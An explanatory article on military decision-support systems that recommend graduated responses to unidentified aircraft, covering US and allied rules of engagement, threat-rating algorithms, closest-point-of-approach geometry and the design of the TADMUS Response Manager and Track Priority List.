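# Graduated response recommendations in military decision-support systems

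## Rules of engagement, standing procedures and the place of advice

A graduated response is a planned series of steps, from gathering information to using force, that a military unit takes only as far as the situation requires. Decision-support systems organise information or recommend actions to a person who makes the decision, and some military ones recommend these steps one at a time. The best-documented example is a US Navy prototype from the 1990s, and newer counter-drone systems raise many of the same problems.

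Suppose a warship is sailing in international waters in peacetime when its radar picks up an aircraft leaving a coastal airfield that airliners and fighters share. The aircraft turns toward the ship, and the display shows it as a numbered track, a contact that the sensors are following. The system first recommends checking whether the aircraft answers an electronic identification signal, comparing its path with known airline routes, and asking a nearby ship what it can see. If the aircraft keeps coming and nothing explains its approach, the system recommends a radio query, and then a warning that identifies the ship and asks the pilot to turn away. As the aircraft gets closer, the system may recommend sending a patrolling fighter to look, or switching on the fire-control radar, which guides weapons and which the pilot may be able to detect. A recommendation to shoot comes last, if at all.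 If the pilot answers convincingly or turns away, the system no longer recommends the remaining steps.

A ship's crew can hold fire too long and be hit by a missile, or fire too readily and destroy an airliner. Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, described the same two dangers for soldiers. Troops may respond too tentatively, as marine sentries with contradictory orders did in Beirut in 1983, when a truck bomb killed 241 marines and sailors. They may also strike too readily, as in Somalia in 1993, when a US soldier who later claimed to have fired a warning shot killed an unarmed civilian who was running away.

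### What binds the operator

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority stating when, where and how military units may use force. The term is broad, and Martins's examples include a bomber crew's duty to confirm that its targeting systems work before attacking a barracks beside a civilian district, a ban on entering neutral waters, and a guard's authority to shoot saboteurs. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior military officer, issues them. Lower-level commanders write rules for their own missions, which must stay within their superiors' rules. They may restrict what the Secretary has approved if they report the restriction upward.

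Rules of engagement (ROE) reflect policy as well as law, and often permit less than the law would allow. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, gives one reason that applies to any staged response: a badly chosen measure can provoke a potential opponent into using force in what it sees as self-defence. Switching on a fire-control radar could easily have this effect.

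A standing operating procedure (SOP) is a unit's written routine for a recurring task, including who reports what to whom. The unit's commander issues it, and the operator must follow it as that commander's instruction. An SOP might require the radar operator to tell a named officer about every unidentified aircraft within a certain distance. An SOP does not give anyone extra authority to use force.

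A pre-planned response is an action, or series of actions, that commanders have agreed in advance for a given type of contact. It saves time because one short order can set several people to work at once. The crew already knows what to do on that order, but the captain who gives it must still decide whether the rules of engagement permit each action on the day. A system's recommendation, by contrast, binds nobody, even when programmers have built the rules and procedures into the software.

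### The US standing rules

The standing rules for US forces abroad are in an instruction dated 13 June 2005. Its core section on self-defence is public, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy of the rest after a freedom-of-information request. The 2020 edition of the Army handbook still treated the instruction as current. No replacement appears to have become public since, although a classified revision could exist.

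The rules for pursuing a mission are permissive. A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has reserved or restricted it through "supplemental measures". Measures numbered 001 to 099 cover actions that need the Secretary's approval, and those numbered 100 to 599 let commanders limit what their own forces do.

In peacetime, an unidentified aircraft is a matter of self-defence, which depends on whether there is a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force against any of them. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that would stop US forces from carrying out their duties. When either is present, the unit commander has an "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit and other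 US forces in the vicinity.

Because self-defence is an obligation, a captain who waits for certainty while an attack develops may have failed in a duty, so holding fire is not automatically the safe choice. That duty belongs to the commander. An individual's right of self-defence is part of the unit's, and the commander may limit it, so an operator cannot launch a missile that the captain has withheld just because the operator feels threatened.

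Commanders at sea judge hostile intent from intelligence, the political and military situation, and technological capabilities. The maritime section states that "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". It then gives examples, but a redaction cuts off the entry for aircraft able to carry missiles, so the indicators most relevant to an approaching aircraft are secret. Even the full text contains only examples rather than a complete test.

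Force in self-defence meets the rules' requirement of necessity once there is a hostile act or hostile intent, and for as long as that conduct continues. Proportionality then limits how much force may be used. The response may be strong enough to be decisive, and may exceed the original threat in means and intensity, but its nature, duration and scope should not go beyond what the defence requires. For example, a threat from one aircraft may justify destroying that aircraft but would not by itself justify a raid on the airfield.

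Under a clause on de-escalation, US forces should also warn the other side, when time and circumstances permit, and give it the chance to withdraw or stop. The Army handbook adds that "de-escalation is not required", so forces are expected to attempt it but may forgo it when time is short.

This clause only partly supports staged steps, because it concerns forces that have already committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. Most of the steps in the example come earlier, when the ship's crew doesn't yet know whether the aircraft is a threat, and a query or warning then serves mainly to gather evidence. The case for force disappears if the pilot answers and turns away, and grows stronger if the pilot acknowledges a warning but keeps descending toward the ship. Silence is harder to interpret, since the pilot may not have heard. The instruction also sets out a short series of steps for disputes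 over sunken or lost US government property. The commander on the scene requests a public notice to mariners, radios the foreign vessels to explain the claim and ask them to keep a safe distance, and reports to higher authority if they refuse.

### Why "imminent" does not mean "immediate"

The definition of hostile intent depends on the word "imminent", which the instruction uses more broadly than everyday English does: "Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." Forces at any level may judge whether the use of force is imminent, based on all the facts and circumstances they know at the time.

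An anti-ship missile leaves a ship's crew little time once an aircraft has launched it. A drafter might therefore let the crew act earlier, because a rule that made them wait for the launch could remove the defence it was supposed to guarantee. On this reading, imminence depends partly on whether the chance to stop an attack is running out. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) reports a US military lawyer's example that stretches the idea much further. Men carry what look like weapons across the Afghan-Pakistani border at a known transfer point, with no troops nearby, and some commanders might conclude that this is the last opportunity to remove a clear threat. The US legal guidance that Gaston quotes still treats force against non-imminent threats as illegal. But a system that measured imminence only by the seconds until an aircraft arrived would apply a different rule from the American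 one.

Once an appropriate authority declares a force hostile, US units may engage its members without first observing a hostile act or hostile intent, unless those members are surrendering or out of the fight through sickness or wounds. The Army handbook describes this as a shift "from conduct to status". Queries and warnings no longer serve to establish intent, and the rules of self-defence do not require them. Identification still matters, perhaps more than before, because permission to engage now depends entirely on the aircraft belonging to the declared force. A response ladder designed for a peacetime patrol would waste time in such a war, while wartime settings left on during a tense peace would remove the steps that protect an airliner.

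### Narrower views among allies

Allies fighting in the same war have understood self-defence differently. Gaston compared how US, French, German and British forces understood it in Afghanistan, using more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. The three European states base a soldier's right of self-defence on domestic criminal law and interpret "imminent" to mean that an attack is under way or about to begin. The United States bases it on the state's own right of self-defence and carries over the looser interpretation of "imminent" that it uses for that right.

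This affects who can switch the authority off. For the Europeans, most cases of hostile act and hostile intent lie beyond self-defence. Firing in them counts as offensive force, needs authorisation under the ROE, and depends on policies that headquarters can tighten. A US unit has the authority at all times, though its commanders can still restrain individual soldiers. Gaston put the same scenarios to soldiers from each country, and the answers diverged:

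| May a soldier fire... | United States | France | Germany, after mid-2009 | Britain, after mid-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first, at someone who seems about to shoot? | Yes | Mostly no | More often yes than the French or British | Often no |
| at a man who has just fired and dropped his weapon? | Yes | No | About half said yes | No |
| at an unarmed man who seems to be reporting troop movements by phone? | Mostly yes, if other signs show an imminent threat | Not without specific authorisation | No | Not without specific information that he is calling in an attack |

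The answers in the table depend on the date, because policy changed while the law of self-defence did not. British practice was close to American practice until July 2007, when Britain placed its forces on peacetime-style rules after heavy fighting in Helmand province had killed many civilians. Germany loosened its rules in 2009, allowing its troops to respond to some cases of hostile intent. A 2005 French statute shielded soldiers from prosecution for force used within their ROE, but they continued to apply the strict standard of self-defence to hostile intent as well.

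Narrow rules also have drawbacks. A German commander expected someone to plant a bomb at a choke point on a road his troops often used, but he could not get advance approval for a sniper to shoot, because anyone digging there might be a farmer. Tight categories can distort reporting. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz called in an airstrike on two hijacked fuel tankers stuck in mud, using the designation for troops under immediate threat. The strike killed an estimated 100 to 150 people, mostly civilians. A senior commander who served there shortly afterwards told Gaston that under the restrictions of the time no other designation would have brought the aircraft.

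Coalition crews looking at the same track can therefore have different permissions. US forces under multinational command follow the coalition's ROE for the mission if the Secretary of Defense authorises it, but they always keep their own right of self-defence. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), written by a team with British, Canadian, Australian and US members, is a common reference for this situation but does not bind any government. The US Army handbook suggests that allied staffs go through exercise rules one at a time and record in a matrix where they agree and where they conflict.

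### The dispute over how broadly US forces read hostile intent

Gaston's most serious finding concerns how US forces interpreted hostile intent. US Marines in Helmand shot a man crossing a river with a yellow fuel can because they associated such cans with bombs. He was unarmed and had no bomb-making material. In another case, a platoon commander mistook the sickles of four women cutting grass for weapons, and his unit fired an anti-tank missile at them. One investigator called the US use of hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012.

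Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. The Army's lessons-learned centre found that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan happened in self-defence situations, but most of the soldiers Gaston interviewed said that nearly all their firing was in self-defence, so the figure is not an error rate. The four armies also faced different conditions. US troops served longer tours, often in heavier fighting. However, French units in Kapisa province stayed restrained under frequent attack, which suggests that danger alone does not explain the difference. US practice also improved with experience. A military lawyer recalled in 2012 that perhaps a third of soldiers had once interpreted digging by a road at night as hostile behaviour, but that none still did after learning more about local farming. Some European soldiers envied the latitude US troops had.

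Military lawyers disagree about how the wording affects soldiers. Corn (2016), in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, attributes the problem to the foundations of the standing rules, which take the law on when states may resort to force and apply it to individuals and small units, within a framework designed for Cold War naval forces. As the US government's view of anticipatory self-defence broadened, so did the authority of a rifle platoon, and the distinction between self-defence and offensive targeting blurred. Corn accepts that a Navy ship is different, because an attack on one can reasonably be considered an attack on the nation. The criticism therefore applies much less to the ship and its unidentified aircraft than to a checkpoint in Iraq.

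John Cherry and Michael Rizzotti, two serving officers, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) that years of hostile-act and hostile-intent language have taught soldiers to think every shot in war needs a self-defence justification. A card that went to more than 150,000 troops in Iraq in 2007 listed only hostile acts and hostile intent as grounds for using force. Cherry and Rizzotti fear that soldiers trained this way might hesitate and let a fighter walk away from a gun battle, although the law of armed conflict would allow an attack. The two officers would justify attacks in such cases under "direct participation in hostilities", the rule under which civilians lose their protection from attack while they take part in the fighting.

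That remedy works only in an armed conflict. In a peacetime encounter at sea, there are no hostilities for the pilot to join, so the captain has to rely on the concepts of hostile act and hostile intent, and on the word "imminent", which the captain of an allied ship alongside might interpret more strictly.

### Recommendation, permission and decision

In the earlier example, once the aircraft has ignored two warnings, the system recommends a third. The rules may already permit force if the captain judges that the aircraft shows hostile intent. The captain decides to wait ninety seconds for a fighter pilot to describe the aircraft. The system's recommendation, the action the rules permit and the captain's decision all differ, but no one has necessarily made a mistake.

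The system generates recommendations from sensor data and stored criteria, and they confer no authority. It can recommend a step that the rules of engagement forbid, because the track carries the wrong identity or because nobody has loaded last week's change to the rules. Permission to fire is rarely an instruction to fire. A commander told Gaston about sometimes coming across a child planting a bomb. This was hostile intent and soldiers could have fired, "but you wouldn't". Whoever holds the authority for a step decides whether to take it, which may be the operator for a radio query and the captain for a missile. Commanders keep their obligations whether they follow the system's advice or wait for advice that never appears.

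## How the system judges a threat

Before a system can recommend a radio query or a warning, it has to estimate how dangerous a track is. This estimate, called the threat rating, may be a number or a label such as high, medium or low.

A ship's radar supplies an aircraft's position, altitude, speed and course. The ship also sends an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, and a cooperating aircraft replies with a code. Other receivers pick up the aircraft's own radar, which may reveal the aircraft's type. The system uses these measurements to calculate other quantities, such as the aircraft's range and bearing from the ship. Any information that helps the system judge the threat is called a cue.

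### What experienced officers look at

The most detailed public account of these cues comes from research connected with the US Navy prototype. The prototype came from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a programme the Navy began after one of its ships mistook an airliner for an attacker and another failed to recognise a real attack. Experienced personnel found the prototype's way of ranking threats too simple, so researchers studied how officers ranked threats themselves. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises those studies and describes an algorithm based on them. The participants in the studies had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs on ships with Aegis, a US Navy air-defence system.

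The researchers found 18 cues, of which officers typically used between 6 and 13 for any one aircraft. They weighted each cue by how often officers used it and how early. The six most important, in order, were the aircraft's origin, its IFF response, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a known air route, and its radar emissions. The other twelve were:

- speed, course, range, recent manoeuvres, and how close the aircraft would pass to the ship;
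- whether it carried weapons, and whether it was near enough to use them;
- how many aircraft were in the formation, and whether they were working with another track;
- whether the aircraft was over land or water, how good the visibility was, and whether friendly forces were nearby.

Officers began with a guess about what the aircraft was. Each guess came with what the researchers call a template: a set of cues to check, the values to expect for each, and a baseline threat rating. The cues officers checked for a suspected airliner overlapped only partly with those for a suspected fighter. The better the aircraft matched the template, the lower the officer rated the threat. Evidence from real incidents also suggests that officers rely on recognition. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes an analysis of 183 decisions from 14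 incidents. Of these, 103 were about what was going on. Officers reached about 87% of them by matching the situation to a familiar pattern, and the rest by building a story that connected the facts.

The algorithm copies this routine. It starts from a template and compares the six critical cues with the template's expected values. Each unexpected value lowers a measure of fit by that cue's weight. The values also raise or lower the threat rating from its baseline, on a scale from 1 to 7. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. The researchers based these amounts on experienced officers' judgements. If all six cues match, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it works through the less important cues until the fit returns to 100% or no cues are left.

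### A worked example

Suppose the aircraft from the earlier example has left the shared airfield and the system is using an airliner template with a baseline rating of 2.0. In the table below, the order of the cues comes from Liebhaber and Feher, but the baseline and adjustments are invented for illustration.

| Critical cue | Expected of an airliner | Observed | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
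| Origin | Airfield with airline traffic | Airfield shared with fighters | +0.5 |
| IFF response | Civilian code | Civilian code | −0.3 |
| Intelligence | No warning | No warning | 0 |
| Altitude | 20,000 feet or more | 10,000 feet | +1.0 |
| Air route | On a known route | Five miles off it | +0.4 |
| Radar emissions | Weather radar | Weather radar | −0.2 |

The rating is now 3.4. The altitude and the air route don't match the template, so the algorithm goes on to the lesser cues, including speed. The rating rises to 3.6 at 250 knots and to 5.2 at 500 knots. If "high" starts at 5 and the remaining cues change nothing, speed alone determines whether the threat is medium or high.

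If the aircraft had been at 25,000 feet and on the air route, all six critical cues would have matched, and the stopping rule would have stopped the algorithm before it considered speed, course or range. An attacker that imitated an airliner on those six cues could therefore avoid the other checks.

### How well the algorithm matched the officers

Liebhaber and Feher compared the algorithm's ratings with those of 17 experienced officers and found a correlation of .708 (p = .022). The algorithm's ratings fell within the range of the officers' disagreements. Like the officers, it rated enemy tracks significantly higher than friendly ones.

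This result is encouraging, but the test was small. A correlation of .708 with that p-value corresponds to about ten data points, which suggests that the comparison covered roughly ten tracks. The test was also not fully independent, because the ratings came from an experiment that had supplied some of the findings behind the model. And the correlation measures agreement with officers' opinions, not accuracy about the aircraft. If the officers shared a mistaken habit, an algorithm that copied it would score well.

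### Closest point of approach

One of the lesser cues is the closest point of approach (CPA), the point at which the aircraft will be nearest to the ship if both keep their present course and speed. Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach Metrics*, give the standard formulas, which collision-avoidance systems also use. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the aircraft's position relative to the ship and $\mathbf{v}$ its velocity relative to the ship, both measured on a flat map. The time to the closest point is

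$$t_{\mathrm{CPA}} = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}$$

and the distance at that moment is

$$d_{\mathrm{CPA}} = \frac{|v_x p_y - v_y p_x|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

If the relative velocity is zero, the distance stays as it is and the formulas don't apply.

For example, an aircraft 40 km east and 9 km north of a stationary ship, flying due west at 0.25 km per second (about 490 knots), has $\mathbf{p} = (40, 9)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (-0.25, 0)$. It will reach its closest point to the ship in 10 divided by 0.0625, or 160 seconds, at a distance of 9 km. A negative time would mean that the aircraft had already passed its closest point. A program that checked only the distance could therefore raise an alarm about an aircraft that had passed overhead and was flying away.

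The formulas assume that neither the aircraft nor the ship turns. If the aircraft in the example turned about 13 degrees towards the ship, the passing distance would drop from 9 km to zero, and the aircraft would reach the ship in 164 seconds. The formulas also describe only the aircraft's path, not the path of any missile it carries. The aircraft is 41 km from the ship, so a pilot with a missile that has a 50 km range could fire immediately without coming closer.

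Sensor errors add further doubt. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) shows that uncertainty about the aircraft's position produces a spread of possible passing distances. A one-degree error in the measured course would move the predicted closest point in the example by about 0.7 km. Dietrich and colleagues add that a system shouldn't calculate the limits on time and distance separately. The earliest possible time may belong to one path and the smallest possible distance to another, so combining them can describe an approach that no single path would produce.

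### Rules, geometry and probability

Liebhaber and Feher's algorithm imitates people, but many other methods don't try to. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) proposes a design for defending ground sites that runs three families of methods side by side.

The simplest systems use rules to flag an aircraft for the operator's attention. A rule may be absolute, such as flagging any aircraft that enters a prohibited zone or starts jamming, or relative, such as flagging an aircraft whose speed suddenly changes from its recent average. These rules need little knowledge of the enemy, but they can't show which of two flagged aircraft is more dangerous.

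Geometric methods turn position and movement into a number between 0 and 1. They mostly need tracking data and the locations of the defended sites. *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework* (Truter, 2016) gives four such formulas. The table applies them to the aircraft in the CPA example, flying level at 3,000 metres. The assumptions are that the aircraft's weapon reaches 20 km, the defended area extends 100 km, and the defenders worry about anything due to pass within 18 km.

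| Measure | How the formula works | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 within weapon range, falling to 0 at the edge of the defended area | 0.74 |
| Course | Cosine of the angle between the aircraft's course and the direction of the site; 0 if it is flying away | 0.97 |
| Passing distance | 1 minus the passing distance divided by the largest distance that matters | 0.50 |
| Altitude | 1 below 5,000 metres, falling to 0 at 10,000 metres | 1.00 |

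An airliner climbing away from a nearby airport could produce these same four values, even though their simple average, 0.80, looks alarming. Lacking better information, Truter based the altitude limits on typical bombing heights in the Second World War, so any aircraft that has just taken off gets the highest possible score for altitude. Truter warns that altitude is a poor guide on its own and that the value of the other measures depends on the weapon. Course matters most for an aircraft with guns, which has to point at its target, and passing distance matters most for unguided bombs. Both are less informative when the weapon is a guided missile.

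Probability methods estimate the chance that an aircraft will destroy a particular site. Roux and van Vuuren's version combines the chance that the aircraft attacks, the chance that its weapon hits, and the chance that a hit disables the site, across the possible combinations of aircraft, weapon and attack technique. In a simplified case with one combination, chances of 10%, 60% and 50% give 3%. If an analyst puts the chance of attack at 50% instead, the result is 15%. The result depends heavily on the chance of attack, which is the hardest of the three to know. The method also needs detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and habits, which Roux and van Vuuren accept is hard to get. They would let operators switch the probability method off when the data are poor, and override the geometric ratings when they have good reason.

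### Machine learning

Researchers have recently tried to learn from data how cues relate to threats. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, trained a system for combat pilots that recognises eight types of target, from airliners to air-to-air missiles. They had no public dataset to use, so they simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each type. Three classifiers classified the flights one second at a time, with accuracies of 81%, 76% and 74%. Combining their outputs and carrying the evidence forward from second to second raised accuracy to 88%, compared with 85% for a standard way of combining evidence.

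The system can also answer "bomber or airliner" when it can't separate the two, which is safer for a pilot than a confident mistake. The researchers count this answer as correct if the target is either one, so the 88% doesn't measure how often the system could tell a bomber from an airliner. The simulation gave both types the same speed range, 75 to 105 metres per second, which is far below an airliner's normal cruising speed.

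The system also predicted intent with 93% accuracy. The researchers defined a target as attacking when it pointed at the pilot's own aircraft and closed in, and used its type to label it hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The system therefore learned to reproduce a rule about direction and type, and the data contained no information about what any pilot planned to do. The rules also overlap, so a target identified only as "bomber or airliner" that heads towards the pilot's aircraft fits the definitions of both hostile and suspicious. Heavy simulated noise reduced the accuracy for intent to about 75%, and the researchers say their method doesn't model deception.

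In *Tree–Hillclimb Search*, Zeng, Peng and Feng (2025) built a Bayesian network for naval air defence. It models how the probabilities of 15 variables, including altitude, heading, radar emissions and threat level, depend on one another, and they trained it on more than 30,000 snapshots from a combat simulator. Learning the network from data alone was unreliable. One standard algorithm left a variable unconnected and produced a loop, which a Bayesian network can't contain. Zeng and colleagues therefore started from a structure drawn by experts and used the data to improve it. However, their scenario was an enemy raid with attack, electronic-warfare and reconnaissance aircraft, so a network trained on it would have little chance to learn what a civilian airliner looks like.

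Missing data are another problem. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Target Behavior and Intent Prediction Under Incomplete Perception*, predict the intent of tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery when sensors lose sight of them. Their system fills short gaps with a model of motion and long gaps with similar past journeys, and it uses the movements of nearby vehicles to estimate those of a missing one. They found that this improved predictions, but an operator would need to know how much of the track behind a rating was observed and how much was filled in.

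### Cues that fit more than one explanation

All these methods depend on cues that are often ambiguous. According to Hutchins and colleagues, crews generally don't consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat, and are more wary of one below 10,000 feet. Many aircraft fly between those altitudes. A low-flying aircraft that slows down may be preparing to aim, or may have an ordinary reason. Civilian and military aircraft can carry the same radar. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that an officer with full information would use about twelve variables to identify an aircraft and infer its intent, and that two or three would rarely be enough.

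A track's changes over time help in judging whether it is a threat. An aircraft at 10,000 feet that has been climbing steadily should be judged differently from one that was at 14,000 feet a minute ago. With older displays, officers had to remember the earlier altitude and calculate the change, often while watching several other tracks. The TADMUS prototype showed the track's history graphically.

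Cues designed for aircraft can also fail with drones. *Data-Fusion-Based Algorithm for Assessing Threat Levels of Low-Altitude and Slow-Speed Small Targets* (2025) covers objects that fly below 1,000 metres and slower than 200 km/h (about 108 knots). A rule that rates faster objects as more dangerous would add little or nothing to the threat rating of an explosive drone in this class.

### Explaining away the evidence

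Liebhaber and Feher found that officers fitted conflicting data into the guess they already had, and found no sign that they switched templates. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, officers offered an explanation or a hypothesis about what the pilot was doing. An officer who believes a track is an airliner might attribute its low altitude to engine trouble. One who believes it is a fighter might decide that its civilian IFF code is a trick.

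Either explanation could be true. But an officer who explains each inconsistent fact separately may never consider whether the facts together point to a different kind of aircraft. Officers also responded more to individual cues than to the overall pattern, and a surprise in a single important cue was often enough to change the rating.

An algorithm that copies officers closely could have this weakness too, since it also starts from a template. To counter it, Liebhaber and Feher recommend a display that shows every cue, with bars on one side for evidence that raises the rating and on the other for evidence that lowers it. The length of each bar shows how much that cue matters. This makes contrary evidence harder to miss, although an officer can still explain it away.

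### Numbers that look too exact

Air-defence officers told the researchers that they had less confidence in a numerical threat rating, because a number implied more precision than the judgement had. They preferred high, medium and low, and thought three levels were enough. The proposed display used these words, although the algorithm still rated threats from 1 to 7.

The worked example supports the officers' view. If the addition for low altitude were 0.7 instead of 1.0, the aircraft flying at 500 knots would score 4.9 instead of 5.2 and drop from high to medium, even though nothing about the aircraft had changed. Replacing the score with a word removes the misleading decimal but keeps the cut-off, so a system that ties its recommendations to these labels could change its advice because of a small difference in someone's estimate. The history of the rating and the evidence bars are probably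 more useful than the label, because they show the officer how close the aircraft was to a different rating.

### Why a high rating is not hostile intent

Hostile intent depends on whether a use of force is imminent, whereas a threat rating mostly measures what an aircraft could do, where it is, and how soon it could act. In an earlier review, *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, Roux and van Vuuren (2007) separate capability, the ability to cause harm, from intent, the will to cause it. They consider capability fairly easy to assess and intent much harder, because the evidence may be scattered over a wide area and a long period, can take almost any form, and has to support a conclusion about someone's state of mind.

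Designers usually use movement as a substitute for intent. Truter, for example, uses an aircraft's course to measure both opportunity and intent. This is useful because an attacker usually has to approach, but an airliner whose route crosses the ship's position also approaches. Other designers instead require intent as an input, as *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) does. Its rating is reasonably higher for a nearby cargo aircraft with intent to attack than for a distant fighter, but someone has to know the cargo aircraft's intent before the system can calculate the score.

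Suppose a country often sends aircraft to watch passing warships. One of its armed fighters might fly fast and straight towards a ship, then turn away at 10 km, as its pilots do every week. The system would rate the threat as high throughout, but the captain might reasonably see no hostile intent. A reliable report that the pilot had orders to attack would change the captain's view, even if the fighter's speed, course and range stayed the same. The system's rating would reflect the report only if someone entered it and the algorithm gave it enough weight. A system can also give a low rating to a slow, distant drone whose operator has already decided to strike.

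Attackers are rare in peacetime, so false alarms are common even with a good system. Suppose one track in 1,000 is an attacker, and the system gives a high rating to 90% of attackers and 5% of everything else. Out of 1,000 tracks, about 50 harmless ones would get a high rating, so only about 2% of high-rated tracks would be attackers. Air-defence officers interviewed in 1992 wanted displays to include such base rates, which show how typical an event is. A priority list without them can mislead, because some track is always at the top, even when nobody is planning to attack.

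## How the system chooses and times the next step

A threat rating helps an officer decide which track to watch, but the officer also needs to know what to do about the track and how long that action can wait. The TADMUS prototype addressed this with two windows. The Response Manager set out the steps for one track, and the Track Priority List gave the next step for each track that needed one. *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995) describes early designs of both windows and what 16 officers thought of them. Seven were commanding officers and nine were tactical action officers, who run a ship's defence for the captain.

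### The Response Manager

The Response Manager showed the pre-planned response to a track as a series of actions, each tied to a range. In the sample display, the first action was to start a package of electronic-warfare measures at 70 nautical miles. Later actions included switching the ship's close-in gun to automatic, giving two warnings, reporting to a senior officer, illuminating the aircraft with the fire-control radar, locking on, and giving a third warning.

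The officer could choose one of three strategies: deconflict, maximise own ship's safety, or avoid engagement. The actions would depend on the choice. Maximising the ship's safety might bring defensive measures forward, for instance, while avoiding engagement might leave more time for warnings. One officer thought the choice was unnecessary because the window should show only the responses the law required. Another pointed out that "deconflict" could also mean keeping friendly aircraft and weapons apart.

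Rummel showed the officers two layouts. One plotted the actions on a chart of time against range and highlighted whatever the crew should do now. The other listed the actions from top to bottom, each with a bar running from the earliest to the latest time to do it. Eighty-seven percent of the officers favored the list, mainly because it was easier to read and had room for prompts.

When an action was due, a "Do it" button appeared beside it and changed to "Done" when the officer clicked it. If the officer hadn't clicked by the end of the allowed time, the button changed to "Done?" for one minute and then to "Missed". The system had no other information about what the crew had done, so "Missed" meant only that nobody had clicked. One officer worked out that six actions in three minutes on each of three tracks would require a click every ten seconds. Seven officers wanted the other consoles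 to report completed actions automatically.

The researchers had expected a time scale to be more useful than a range scale, since it saves the officer a calculation, but several officers preferred range because their battle orders and the weapons' limits were already in miles. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe a later version that put the bars on a range scale. A moving pointer showed the track's range and speed, and colours showed which actions the crew had taken.

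Most recorded errors in earlier TADMUS experiments were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures, and the Response Manager was designed to address them. Hutchins and colleagues also wanted to avoid a "checklist mentality" that would discourage officers' initiative. Their version used the bar to name the action and the pointer to show why it was due.

### The Track Priority List

Each line of the Track Priority List covered one track. It gave up to three guesses about the track's intent, a status, the next action and a permitted delay. These lines come from Rummel's sample display:

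| Status | Next action | Permitted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Engage | 30 seconds |
| Immediate | Lock on | 30 seconds |
| More info | Illuminate with fire-control radar | 24 seconds |
| More info | Report to senior officer | 60 seconds |
| More info | First warning | 60 seconds |
| More info | Request a course change | 120 seconds |
| No factor | None | None |

"More info" covered steps as different as an internal report to a senior officer and illuminating the aircraft with the fire-control radar.

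The permitted delay was also easy to misread. Several actions could be open for a track at once. The list showed the first of them in the planned order, but the delay beside it came from the open action with the least time left. Suppose a radio query can wait 90 seconds but a report to a senior officer has to go out within 30. The list would show the query with a delay of 30 seconds. An officer who spent all 30 seconds on the query would miss the deadline for the report, which the line didn't show. Rummel explains that the designers assumed the first action had to be finished before the next could begin.

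Officers disagreed about how to order the tracks. The existing Aegis list ordered them by the last opportunity to engage, and two officers wanted to combine this with the track's identity and how soon the track could fire. Another thought automatic ordering was unrealistic, because the crew usually doesn't know a track's weapons, and assuming the worst makes every track look urgent. Officers also complained that the prototype drew too much attention to a single track and ignored friendly forces, which might be better placed to deal with the aircraft.

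### Calculating the action window

The action window is the time between the earliest and latest moment at which a step is useful. If a track is at range $R$ and closes at a constant speed $v$, its range after time $t$ is $R - vt$. It reaches a threshold range $r$ when $R - vt = r$, so

$$t = \frac{R-r}{v}.$$

This formula gives the two ends of the window when used for the range at which a step becomes useful and the range at which it becomes too late.

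In the following invented example, a contact is 80 nautical miles away and closing at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute. The last column shows the times for a contact closing twice as fast.

| Step | Range (nautical miles) | Minutes at 480 knots | Minutes at 960 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio query | 50 | 3.75 | 1.875 |
| First warning | 40 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Second warning | 30 | 6.25 | 3.125 |
| Last decision | 20 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

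If each window lasts until the next threshold, the crew has 75 seconds for each step at 480 knots and 37.5 seconds at 960. Suppose a warning takes 20 seconds to transmit and the crew allows the pilot 30 seconds to respond. At 480 knots, the crew has time for the second warning if they start it within 25 seconds after the aircraft crosses the 30-mile mark. At 960 knots, the aircraft reaches the last decision point before the pilot's time to respond is up.

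Closing speed is the rate at which the range to the ship shrinks, and it is often less than the aircraft's own speed. An aircraft flying at 480 knots on a course 60 degrees off the direct line to the ship closes at 240 knots. If it turns directly towards the ship, the remaining times halve. The system must therefore recalculate every window whenever the aircraft's course or speed changes.

This helps explain the dispute over scales. Suppose the aircraft in the example doubles its speed at 50 miles. On a time scale, the remaining bars shrink and jump towards the present. On a range scale they stay where they are, which is easier to follow, but the officer may not notice that the last decision is now less than two minutes away. Rummel suggested adding a line to the range scale showing how far the track would travel in the next minute.

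The same calculation can help designers decide how much work to automate. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, divided the time an incoming threat allows among the tasks of defence, from detection to engagement, then used simulations to test where automation would save time.

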